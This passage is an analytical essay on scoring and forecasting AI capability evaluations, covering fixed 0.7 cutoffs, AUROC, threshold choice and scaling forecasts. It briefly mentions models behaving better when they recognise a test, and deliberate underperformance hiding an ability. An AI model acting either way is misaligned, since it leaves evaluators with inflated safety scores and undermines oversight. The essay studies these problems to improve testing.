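The agents' work is identical in every row. A tester who applied the 0.7 rule to these pass rates would find four competent agents, two or none, depending on where the graders had set the bar for passing a task. The choice of bar can also hide a difference between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both running in OpenAI's Codex program, had the same pass rate when the bar was 75 per cent, but at 85 per cent GPT-5.6 Sol passed 43 per cent of tasks and GPT-6 Luna passed 30 per cent.

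### Telling a test from real use

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) examined whether 37 configurations of open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, could tell when a conversation was a test. Developers have little reason to want this ability in a model. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety scores will be too high.

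The models rated 500 chat transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The researchers summarised each model's ratings as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher picks a cutoff and counts every transcript rated above it as an evaluation. The share of evaluations correctly identified goes on one axis, and the share of real conversations mistaken for evaluations goes on the other. Repeating this for every possible cutoff traces out the curve, so the area under it does not depend on any single cutoff.

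The AUROC is also the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher rating than a random real one. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) explains it for medicine as the probability that a prediction model gives a higher risk to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. Suppose two test transcripts get ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The ratings put three of the four possible pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ratings would give about 0.5, and perfect ones would give 1.

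Of the 37 configurations, 24 did better than chance at the usual significance level, while luck alone would have produced about two. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for the human baseline. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, these become 0.43 and 0.64.

A 0.7 cutoff would summarise these results poorly. It would exclude most of the models that could detect tests, because they scored only a little above chance, even though there was good evidence that they had some of the ability. It would include Qwen3-14B, which put 71 per cent of pairs in the right order. Nothing special seems to happen at 0.7 either. Scores rose by only about 0.07 with each tenfold increase in parameters, so a family of models on that trend would cross 0.7 gradually.

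The score also doesn't show what the models were detecting. Tests often look different from ordinary conversations, for instance because they contain multiple-choice questions. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a second set of 5,733 prompts that paired each format with each purpose, so that some prompts looked like a benchmark but came from real use, and others looked casual but were tests.

On this set, the best AUROC was 0.622. Google's Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, both about the level of guessing. They correctly classified more than 90 per cent of the tests that looked like benchmarks, but almost none of the real uses that looked like benchmarks. They had apparently learned to recognise a benchmark's format and treated everything in that format as a test.

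Kearns calls the general issue construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A higher cutoff would not solve it. If every test in the first set of transcripts looked like a test, a model could score 0.95 from format alone and still be unable to recognise a test written as a casual request.

It is plausible that nobody trained these models to detect tests, but their training clearly affected the ability. Fine-tuning on instructions raised the AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. That training may have included many exercises that resembled tests. To find out whether the ability was a side effect of those exercises, a developer would have to change them and measure again, because the finished model's AUROC does not show what caused the ability.

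### Anthropic's thresholds

The same system card for Mythos Preview shows how a developer uses cutoffs when making decisions. One test, an internal suite of AI research tasks, has a threshold of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Claude Opus 4.6 0.612 and Mythos Preview 0.65.

All three models passed, two of them by about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.7, all three would have failed. Either threshold gives the three models the same label and hides the rise from 0.604 to 0.65. If the suite contained 100 tasks scored right or wrong, the standard error would be about 0.05, so even Mythos Preview's result would be compatible with a true score below the original threshold.

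Anthropic designed the threshold to rule out the ability to speed up AI research dramatically. A model that failed these tasks would lack skills it probably needed to do that. But a model could pass and still be a poor researcher, because the tasks were short and clearly defined. Once every new model passed, the suite could no longer rule the ability out, and Anthropic did not use it to decide whether Mythos Preview had reached the level of concern.

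Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of working with the model, and judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. One of the 18 employees it surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic acknowledges that these judgments are harder for outsiders to check than a score, but they concern the ability that matters for the decision.

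Other tests in the system card have thresholds with a clearer basis, and most of them are nowhere near 0.7.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research suite | 0.60 | 0.612 | 0.65 | Neither |
| Writing a compiler | 0.90, equal to 40 hours of human work | 0.658 | 0.772 | Mythos Preview only |
| First long virology task | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | Both |
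| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.483 | 0.574 | Neither |

In every row, the 0.7 cutoff gives at least one model a different label than Anthropic's line does. The last row is the most worrying because a tester using the fixed cutoff would report that neither model had shown anything notable, even though both scored more than twice as well as the experts.

Anthropic's own cutoffs can also separate models with nearly equal scores. On the first long virology task, Opus 4.6 scored just below 0.80 and Mythos Preview just above it, a difference of only 0.02. Anthropic did not treat the crossing as decisive. It also ran a trial in which biologists used each model to write a laboratory protocol, and counted the errors serious enough to make the whole procedure fail. The protocols averaged 6.6 such errors out of a possible 18 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview.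 A result counted as notable only if the average was below 1.8. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was more capable but had much the same risk profile for known biological weapons.

### Where 0.7 comes from

People probably choose 0.7 for an AI test because the number is familiar. Several fields use it as a standard, but each applies it to a different measure, and it is usually less authoritative than people assume.

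The best-known case comes from psychology. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people and not measurement error. Researchers routinely say that a reliability of .70 is acceptable and credit the psychologist Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, went back to the book and found that Nunnally had recommended different figures for different purposes:

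| Purpose | Reliability Nunnally recommended | Typical error, in standard deviations of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Early stages of research, to save time and energy | .70 | 0.55 |
| Basic research | .80 | 0.45 |
| Important decisions about individuals | .90 at least, preferably .95 | 0.32, or 0.22 at .95 |

The last column is √(1 − reliability). Nunnally was uneasy about any error in decisions about individuals, and pointed out that even at a reliability of .90, the typical error is almost a third of a standard deviation.

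Lance and colleagues then searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 90 articles that cited the book, 40 of them for the .70 rule. Only four of the 40 discussed early research or the development of a new questionnaire. Most reported ordinary research, for which Nunnally had recommended .80.

Another .70 cutoff has even less basis. Organisational researchers use an index called r_wg to measure how closely group members agree, and many require at least .70 before averaging the members' answers. Some cite a 1984 paper by Lawrence James and two colleagues, but it contains no such recommendation. Lance and colleagues traced the figure to a telephone call in February 1987, which another researcher reported in a 1990 article, and to a chapter by James that used .70 in its examples. That researcher justified the number by pointing out that Nunnally had given the same one for reliability, although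 agreement and reliability are different quantities.

Medical researchers also often attach labels to AUROC values. White and colleagues found published scales that called values between 0.7 and 0.8 "acceptable" or "fair", and concluded that the boundaries have "no scientific basis". They collected 306,888 values from the abstracts of medical papers and found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. Some researchers probably reanalysed their data, or chose among several results, to get a better label. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* reports a similar excess at .70 in three large collections of psychological results for Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of reliability.

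A well-known cutoff for emergence would tempt companies to adjust their testing to get the result they want. A company that wanted to advertise a surprising ability could try more prompts or add attempts until the score passed 0.7, while one that would have to add costly safeguards above 0.7 could stop trying at 0.68.

AI researchers also borrow standards for agreement between graders, which matter when a second model marks the answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticises them for using a scale from behavioural science that calls agreement above 0.61 "substantial", and says the scale has no special authority in AI evaluation. It proposes minimums of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about releasing a model. These vary with the stakes, as Nunnally's did. However, they apply to agreement between graders, who can agree perfectly that a model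 got only 12 per cent of the answers right.

### Decisions still need a line

A fixed cutoff can still be reasonable, because a company has to decide whether to release a model and a regulator has to decide whether to require an audit. A score of 0.74 with a margin of error does not settle either decision until somebody has chosen which scores call for action. A fixed rule is also easy to apply and explain, and it is harder to bend afterwards than a case-by-case judgment.

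Changing the passing score may also affect comparisons between models less than it affects the description of a single model. When *EverydayBench* varied the passing score between 75 and 90 per cent, the order of the 19 combinations stayed almost the same, and each new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the original. The correlation fell to 0.87 at 95 per cent, where almost nothing passed. Ranking by pass rate instead of average score made more difference in some cases. Alibaba's Qwen Code program, running GPT-6 Sol, came eighth by pass rate and seventeenth by average score.

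*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, notes that doctors need categories to decide on treatment, but researchers don't need them to analyse data. AI testers can likewise report the full score and its margin of error, and apply a cutoff only when someone has to act. They should base the cutoff on the decision being made.

#### Asking experts about each question

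Examiners who set pass marks for professional licences often use the Angoff method. Each expert on a panel imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The average of these estimates becomes the pass mark.

Suppose a panel does this for Test B. It gives the borderline candidate a 0.9 probability of answering each of 40 easy questions correctly, 0.5 for each of 100 harder ones and 0.3 for each of the remaining 60. The expected number of right answers is 36 + 50 + 18 = 104, so the pass mark is 104/200, or 0.52, and the model's score of 0.55 is just above it. If the questions had been easier, with a probability of 0.9 on 140 of them and 0.6 on the other 60, the pass mark would have been 0.81 under the same standard.

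The method adjusts for difficulty and guessing, provided the experts allow for both. Its weakness with AI is that the borderline candidate is human. A person who can answer a difficult virology question can almost certainly do simpler laboratory planning, so a licence examiner does not have to test everything. A model may answer the question well but plan badly. Expert estimates also vary, and experts may underestimate how hard a question is for someone who does not already know the answer. Comparing a model with experts' measured scores, as Anthropic did for the virology questions with images, removes the need for these estimates, but a model that matches the experts may still lack related skills that they have.

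#### Weighing false alarms against misses

If a tester can estimate the probability p that a dangerous ability is present, the best line depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting when the ability is absent. Let M be the cost of a miss, which means failing to act when it is present. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

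p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the company should act when the probability exceeds 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 would make sense only if a false alarm were 7/3 times as bad as a miss, which would be hard to justify for a weapons test.

This line applies to a probability, not a test score. To convert it to a score, the tester needs to know how well models with and without the ability would do. Suppose a test has 50 yes/no questions, and a model with the ability gets each one right with probability 0.75, while a model without it guesses. Each right answer then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. If the odds were even before the test, the lines are as follows.

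| Relative cost of mistakes | Right answers needed before acting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 100 times as much | 28 | 0.56 |
| A miss costs 10 times as much | 30 | 0.60 |
| Equal | 32 | 0.64 |
| A false alarm costs 10 times as much | 34 | 0.68 |
| A false alarm costs 100 times as much | 36 | 0.72 |

A model needs 36 right answers to score above 0.7. Under these assumptions, that is the best cutoff only if a false alarm is between about 44 and 133 times as bad as a miss. A safety tester would normally consider a miss worse. The best cutoff is also higher if the ability seemed unlikely before the test, since the tester then needs stronger evidence.

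The same reasoning gives a very different threshold for open questions. Suppose a model with the ability would get 30 per cent of Test C's 200 questions right, and a model without it would get 1 per cent right by luck. If the two possible errors are equally bad, and the model is as likely to have the ability as not, the threshold is 19 right answers, a score of 0.095. The model got 24 right, which is enough to justify action even though its score of 0.12 is below the fixed cutoff of 0.7.

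The calculation can be wrong because the harm from rare disasters is hard to estimate and nobody knows exactly how a model with a dangerous ability would score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI companies set thresholds in terms of capabilities, as a proxy for risk, without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be. The formula at least shows which estimates a threshold depends on, so people can debate those instead of the number.

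#### Choosing the line before the test

A tester who has already seen a score of 0.74 can make the model pass by choosing a threshold of 0.7 or fail by choosing 0.75. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore asks evaluators to define their thresholds before they run a test and to state whether they did.

It also recommends separate cutoffs for ruling an ability in and ruling it out. A model probably lacks the ability if it fails a very easy test, and probably has it if it passes a very hard one. Scores in between require more testing. For Test A, a tester might have decided in advance to rule the ability out if the whole 95 per cent interval was below 0.6, and to rule it in if the whole interval was above 0.7. The actual interval, 0.60 to 0.84, meets neither condition, so the tester would write more questions.

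Fixed cutoffs also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's AI research suite served a clear purpose while models were failing it, but no longer did once they all passed. For comparisons between models, the Frontier Model Forum looks for tests that separate stronger models from weaker ones "regardless of absolute score", and notes that developers usually write harder versions when a test no longer separates them.

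### A line for acting and evidence of emergence

If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company should add safeguards whether or not it trained the model to do so. Researchers may be interested to find that a model can match Swedish proverbs with German ones without having been trained to, but that is no reason to delay a release.

A score can be high enough to require action without being evidence of emergence. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of exercises in repairing software, expects it to score 0.85 on a test of finding vulnerabilities, and measures 0.86. That score may pass the cutoff for stronger security, but the ability was trained and expected. Another model might have no such training and score 0.20 when its developer expected 0.02. That result could fall below every cutoff for action and still be the more important discovery, because the developer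 must be wrong about something in the model's training or abilities.

Changing the cutoff cannot separate these two cases, because they differ in what the models were trained on and what their developers had reason to expect. To judge whether 0.74 on Test A is remarkable, a tester has to compare it with the score predicted for that model from its training and the results of similar models.

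## What score training should lead one to expect

An expected score is the score a forecaster predicts for a model before it is tested. The prediction is based on the model's training and the results of other models, and it has a margin of error. Testers can then check whether the model scored higher than predicted, rather than whether it passed a fixed cutoff such as 0.7.

### Measuring surprise

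The simplest measure of surprise divides the gap between the two scores by the combined error of the forecast and the test:

surprise = (s − e) / √(f² + e(1 − e)/n)

Here s is the observed score, e is the expected score, f is the standard error of the forecast and n is the number of test items. The second term under the root is the sampling error the test would have if the forecast were exactly right, so it uses e rather than s. A surprise near 0 means the model did about as well as expected. A surprise above 2 should be rare if the forecaster judged the errors correctly.

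Suppose a forecaster who knew what the invented model had practiced in training, but had not seen its results, made the forecasts in this table.

| Test | Expected score | Forecast error | Sampling error | Observed score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.55 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 5.2 |

The 0.7 cutoff flagged only Test A, the only unsurprising result. The model had trained on thousands of similar yes/no questions and scored about as well as one would expect from that training. It scored below 0.7 on Tests B and C, but far above the forecast for each.

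The figure for Test C is less impressive than it looks, because the formula treats errors as normally distributed, which works badly near zero. A normal curve centred on 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02 gives a 31 per cent chance that the true score is negative. On that curve, a surprise of 5.2 would happen about once in ten million forecasts. A beta distribution with the same mean and standard error stays between 0 and 1 and has a long upper tail. On that distribution, the model has about a 1 in 160 chance of getting 24 or more questions right. The same method gives about 1 in 10,000 for Test B, so B is probably the more surprising result.

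A score far above the forecast shows only that the forecast was wrong. The model may have an ability that nobody trained, but the training data may also have contained practice that the forecaster didn't know about, or the scoring rule may accept bad answers. An untrained ability can also produce a score that matches the forecast, if the forecaster expected the model to pick it up. A score far below the forecast is also worth investigating, since a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance could be hiding an ability.

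### Chance and the previous model

The weakest forecast is that the model will score at chance, with the forecast error set to zero. Against that forecast, the surprise is 3.4 on Test A and 9.8 on Test B. Both figures are good evidence that the model can do something, but chance is the score predicted for a model with no relevant ability, and nobody expected this model to have none.

The previous model's score is a better starting point for the forecast. The tester runs the same items on the old model, adds the average gain between earlier generations on similar tests, and uses the spread of those gains to estimate the error. Suppose the old model scored 0.28 on Test B, and the last four gains on comparable tests were 0.01, 0.05, 0.00 and 0.06. The average gain is 0.03, so the forecast is 0.31. The gains have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the old model's score has a sampling error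 of about 0.03. Combining these with the uncertainty from averaging only four gains gives a forecast error of about 0.05.

This method assumes that the next generation will improve about as much as earlier ones did. It fails when a developer starts training its models differently, and it gives little basis for a prediction when every earlier model scored at chance.

### Extrapolating through loss

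A developer can also forecast from small models that it trains for the purpose, in two stages. The first predicts the large model's pretraining loss, and the second turns the loss into a score:

1. Train several small models in the same way and fit a curve such as L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the number of computing operations and E is the loss that no amount of training removes.
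2. Fit a second curve to the small models' losses and test scores. For a multiple-choice test with chance level c, it might be s = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))), where L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between chance and perfect.
3. Read the large model's loss off the first curve and its score off the second.

The second stage causes most of the problems. In this invented example, two versions of the second curve, one with L₀ = 1.90 and one with L₀ = 1.75, fit the small models about equally well.

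| Computing operations | Loss | Score if L₀ = 1.90 | Score if L₀ = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.40 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 10²¹ | 2.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 1.87 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

On a test with 200 questions, the sampling error for each small model is about 0.03, so the tester could hardly tell 0.30 from 0.26. But the forecasts for the large model differ by 0.25. The tester can therefore learn very little from small models' near-chance scores about where the rise will begin.

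Average scores over many tests are easier to predict from loss than scores on single tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared 30 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that the models' average scores rose almost in a straight line with how well they compressed outside text. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens need fewer bits. An average can follow a straight line even when the individual tests do not, since one test may rise early and another late.

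Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would show a lower loss per token even if they were no better at predicting the text.

### Prediction from other tests

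A forecaster who can't train small models can use the published results of existing ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with about 100 public models. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, to reduce each model's scores to a few values. Three values captured about 97 per cent of the variation.
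3. Fit the score on the test of interest to those values with log(s/(1 − s)) = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃, where S₁ to S₃ are the three values.
4. Put the new model's values into the formula. If nobody has tested the new model yet, estimate its values from its computing budget and the trend in its own family.

Model families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, so the last step fits a separate line for each. With this approach, the researchers could predict some apparently sudden jumps from weaker models' results, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. The forecast still requires that some models in the sample have begun improving on the test. It can also overstate the ability of a family that has trained heavily on benchmark-style questions, because that training inflates all of the family's values.

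Item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers, does something similar with one number for each model. Ho and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. (C no longer stands for computing here.) A computer program estimates all these numbers together from a table of results. The table can have many gaps, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference note on the method, explains, because every benchmark that two models share helps to place both of them on the same scale.

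Suppose a model has a capability of 1.5 on this scale, and an open-answer test has a difficulty of 2.0 and a steepness of 2. The expected score is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. Epoch AI estimated that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on average, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. It extends that trend in what it calls a naive forecast. A year of progress at that rate would raise the model's capability to 2.1 and its expected score to 0.55.

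A single number for capability can't show that a model is unusually good at one kind of task. This limitation helps in finding untargeted capabilities, because the model's results on other tests predict what an ordinary model of the same overall strength would score, and any difference between that prediction and the model's actual score is specific to the task.

A forecast from training tests whether the model did better than its developer should have expected, for whatever reason, while a forecast from the model's other results tests whether this one ability stands out. Suppose the invented model turned out stronger than expected on everything, and its other results implied a score of 0.45 on Test B, again with a forecast error of 0.05. The surprise would fall from 4.0 to 1.6, because most of it came from the general improvement. A tester with 40 such results who used only the forecast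 from training might report that one improvement as 40 separate discoveries.

### Fine-tuning small models to forecast a jump

All these methods struggle when every available model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial way round this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models rise above chance, and with more examples, even weaker ones can do so. The forecaster can measure this movement and work backwards:

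1. Fine-tune a series of small models on different amounts of data from the task.
2. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise above chance.
3. Fit a curve to how that point moves as the number of examples changes.
4. Extend the curve to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary model should start to succeed.

In simplified form, a model with loss L scores c + k × max(0, E(D) − L) after fine-tuning on D examples, where c is the chance score, k is a constant and E(D) is the loss below which scores start to improve. Suppose E(D) is 2.4 for 10,000 examples, 2.3 for 1,000 and 2.2 for 100. Each tenfold cut in data lowers it by 0.1, so it should be about 2.1 with ten examples in a prompt. A developer whose next model will have a loss of 2.05 should expect it to do better than chance with such a prompt, even though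 every small model has failed without fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger open models had already improved. Using only small models, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would beat chance. A new generation of models may use ten times as much compute as the last, so this range is short. The method also needs training data for the task, so it only works for abilities someone has already thought of.

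### How good the forecasts have been

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The second forecast assumed that the average of −log(success rate) over the problems falls as a power law in training compute.

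The report is less encouraging about other tests. One task, hindsight neglect, requires a model to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also chose which successful forecasts to describe, so the report doesn't give the share of all forecasts that were right.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) attributes the particular difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to their dependence on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a model will give the right answer a probability of 0.30. The model is marked right if the other three options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrong if they get 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. The forecaster would also have to predict how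 the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, and those changes are much less regular. The paper reports that the link between scale and performance weakened at each step from raw probabilities to a final score.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that a straight-line scaling law fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases. The rest included tasks where scores jumped suddenly, stayed flat, fluctuated or got worse with scale, so a forecaster who assumes smooth improvement will usually be too confident. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely.

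The newest evidence comes from figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for judging progress by pretraining loss, also expressed as log-perplexity, and released the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who extended the old trend by nine months would have expected a fall of 0.017, but the new trend gives 0.117.

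Some of this may come from the measurement. OpenAI used held-out text from its own code and acknowledges that there was not much of it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. But even a small shift in trend can spoil a forecast that relies on many years of steady progress.

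Researchers can also forecast loss well without knowing which abilities will come with it. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

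Forecasts also have to allow for luck in training. The experiments with random starts showed that models trained in the same way can split into successes and failures, so a single forecast score may not be close to any of them. In that case, a forecaster should give the probability of success and a separate expected score for each group.

### Why computing power is a poor guide

The total computing used to train a model is a much worse guide to what it can do than its loss is, although outsiders can sometimes estimate the computing when they know nothing else about the model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained why when he published the company's own loss figures in December 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

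Suppose better methods cut the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of five every year. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would then achieve what took 2.5 × 10²⁶ two years earlier. A curve fitted to the older models would badly underestimate the new model's performance, so its good results would look like a surprising ability.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training, but a reply there points out that "most" means the largest models could have used more. An outsider still couldn't put a reliable number into the formula for any one model.

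Loss has a different weakness in that it leaves out reinforcement learning, although Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The table gives loss and scores on Anthropic's capability index for several older models, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within a company.

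| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which are not reasoning models, would predict an index score of about 128 for o3, but o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

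Loss predicts scores better when a company changes its post-training less from one model to the next. 机器之心 reports the loss and index score of four Claude models released since June 2026. Across the four, losses fall from 0.250 to 0.237 and scores rise from 169.9 to 179.4. A straight line through these points predicts a score of about 188 for an unreleased November model with a loss of 0.225, and the model actually scored 186.3.

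This is a good result, but four data points support only a very rough forecast. The usual 95 per cent range would be about 19 points either way, wide enough to include almost any plausible score. The line also overestimated two other unreleased models, by about 4 points and 2 points. All three forecasts were too high, perhaps because the unreleased models had had less post-training.

An outsider forecasting a finished model's score therefore needs to know its loss, how much reinforcement learning it had and, ideally, on what kinds of task. Companies rarely publish the last two.

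### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend

Two organisations compared a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a forecast. Epoch AI combined about fifteen computer-security benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into an index like the one described above. It then drew a straight line through the leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

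The lower end of the 90 per cent interval for Mythos Preview is four months below the estimate. That distance is about 1.6 standard errors, so the standard error is roughly 2.4 months and the surprise, measured as the distance from the trend in standard errors, is about 2.9. This would be strong evidence of a departure from the trend if the interval also accounts for how far leading models normally stray from it. If the interval reflects only uncertainty about the model's own score and the position of the trend line, the surprise is smaller. GPT-5.5's lead suggests that being a few months ahead was not extraordinary that spring.

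Much of the lead came from four sets of tests that were still hard enough to separate the models, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Scores on two older benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, were close to the maximum, so they could show little difference. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of its 898 vulnerabilities could be exploited as the test required, so Epoch AI treated 65 per cent as a perfect score. This raised Mythos Preview's score for its 157 successes from 0.17 to 0.27. Epoch AI reports that any maximum of 50 per cent or more would have given similar results.

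The comparison also depended on the version of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, and the version released in April was much stronger. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint had good reason to say that the two were about equally capable.

Anthropic made a broader comparison using its own version of the capability index, which covers general ability. According to a companion note, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic concluded that the model's gains were above the previous trend, though how far above depended on where the analysts let the trend change.

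| Where the new trend starts | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The steeper estimate depends on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An error of one point in either model's score changes the slope of a line through the two by six points a year. If the line starts at Opus 4.5, more than four months before Mythos Preview, the same error changes the slope by less than three points a year. Picking the starting point after seeing the graph can also make the change look larger than it was.

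The score was uncertain because few of the tests were hard enough for the model. On the invented test with a steepness of 2, a rise from 0.50 to 0.53 corresponds to 0.06 units of capability, or about five weeks of progress at 0.6 units a year. A rise from 0.95 to 0.98 corresponds to 0.47 units, or more than nine months. When a model answers nearly everything correctly, one or two faulty questions can shift its estimated capability by months of progress.

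Later system cards support the smaller estimates. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend, but it is a smaller and cheaper model, so its result doesn't rule out a lasting change at the top of the range. The card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, describes its security skills as only modestly above those of Mythos Preview. On one test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6 per cent. In security, the pattern looks more like one large step than the start of a trend four times as steep.

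General ability did keep rising faster than before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that by November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That is close to the lower of Anthropic's two ratios. METR thought AI assistance had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

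Other interpretations fit the same data. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with different sets of models and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matches the data quite well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, a forecaster who extended Anthropic's own trend would have been surprised by a change that OpenAI's record might have led them to expect.

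Mythos Preview was almost certainly better at exploiting vulnerabilities than the trend predicted, but the size of that gap can't show whether Anthropic trained it to do so.

### What to write down before a test

Most of these arguments began after the results were known, when it is easy to find a baseline that makes a score look remarkable or ordinary. A tester can avoid this by recording the forecast and the method behind it before running the test, along with the range of likely scores, the elicitation budget and the result that would count as a surprise.

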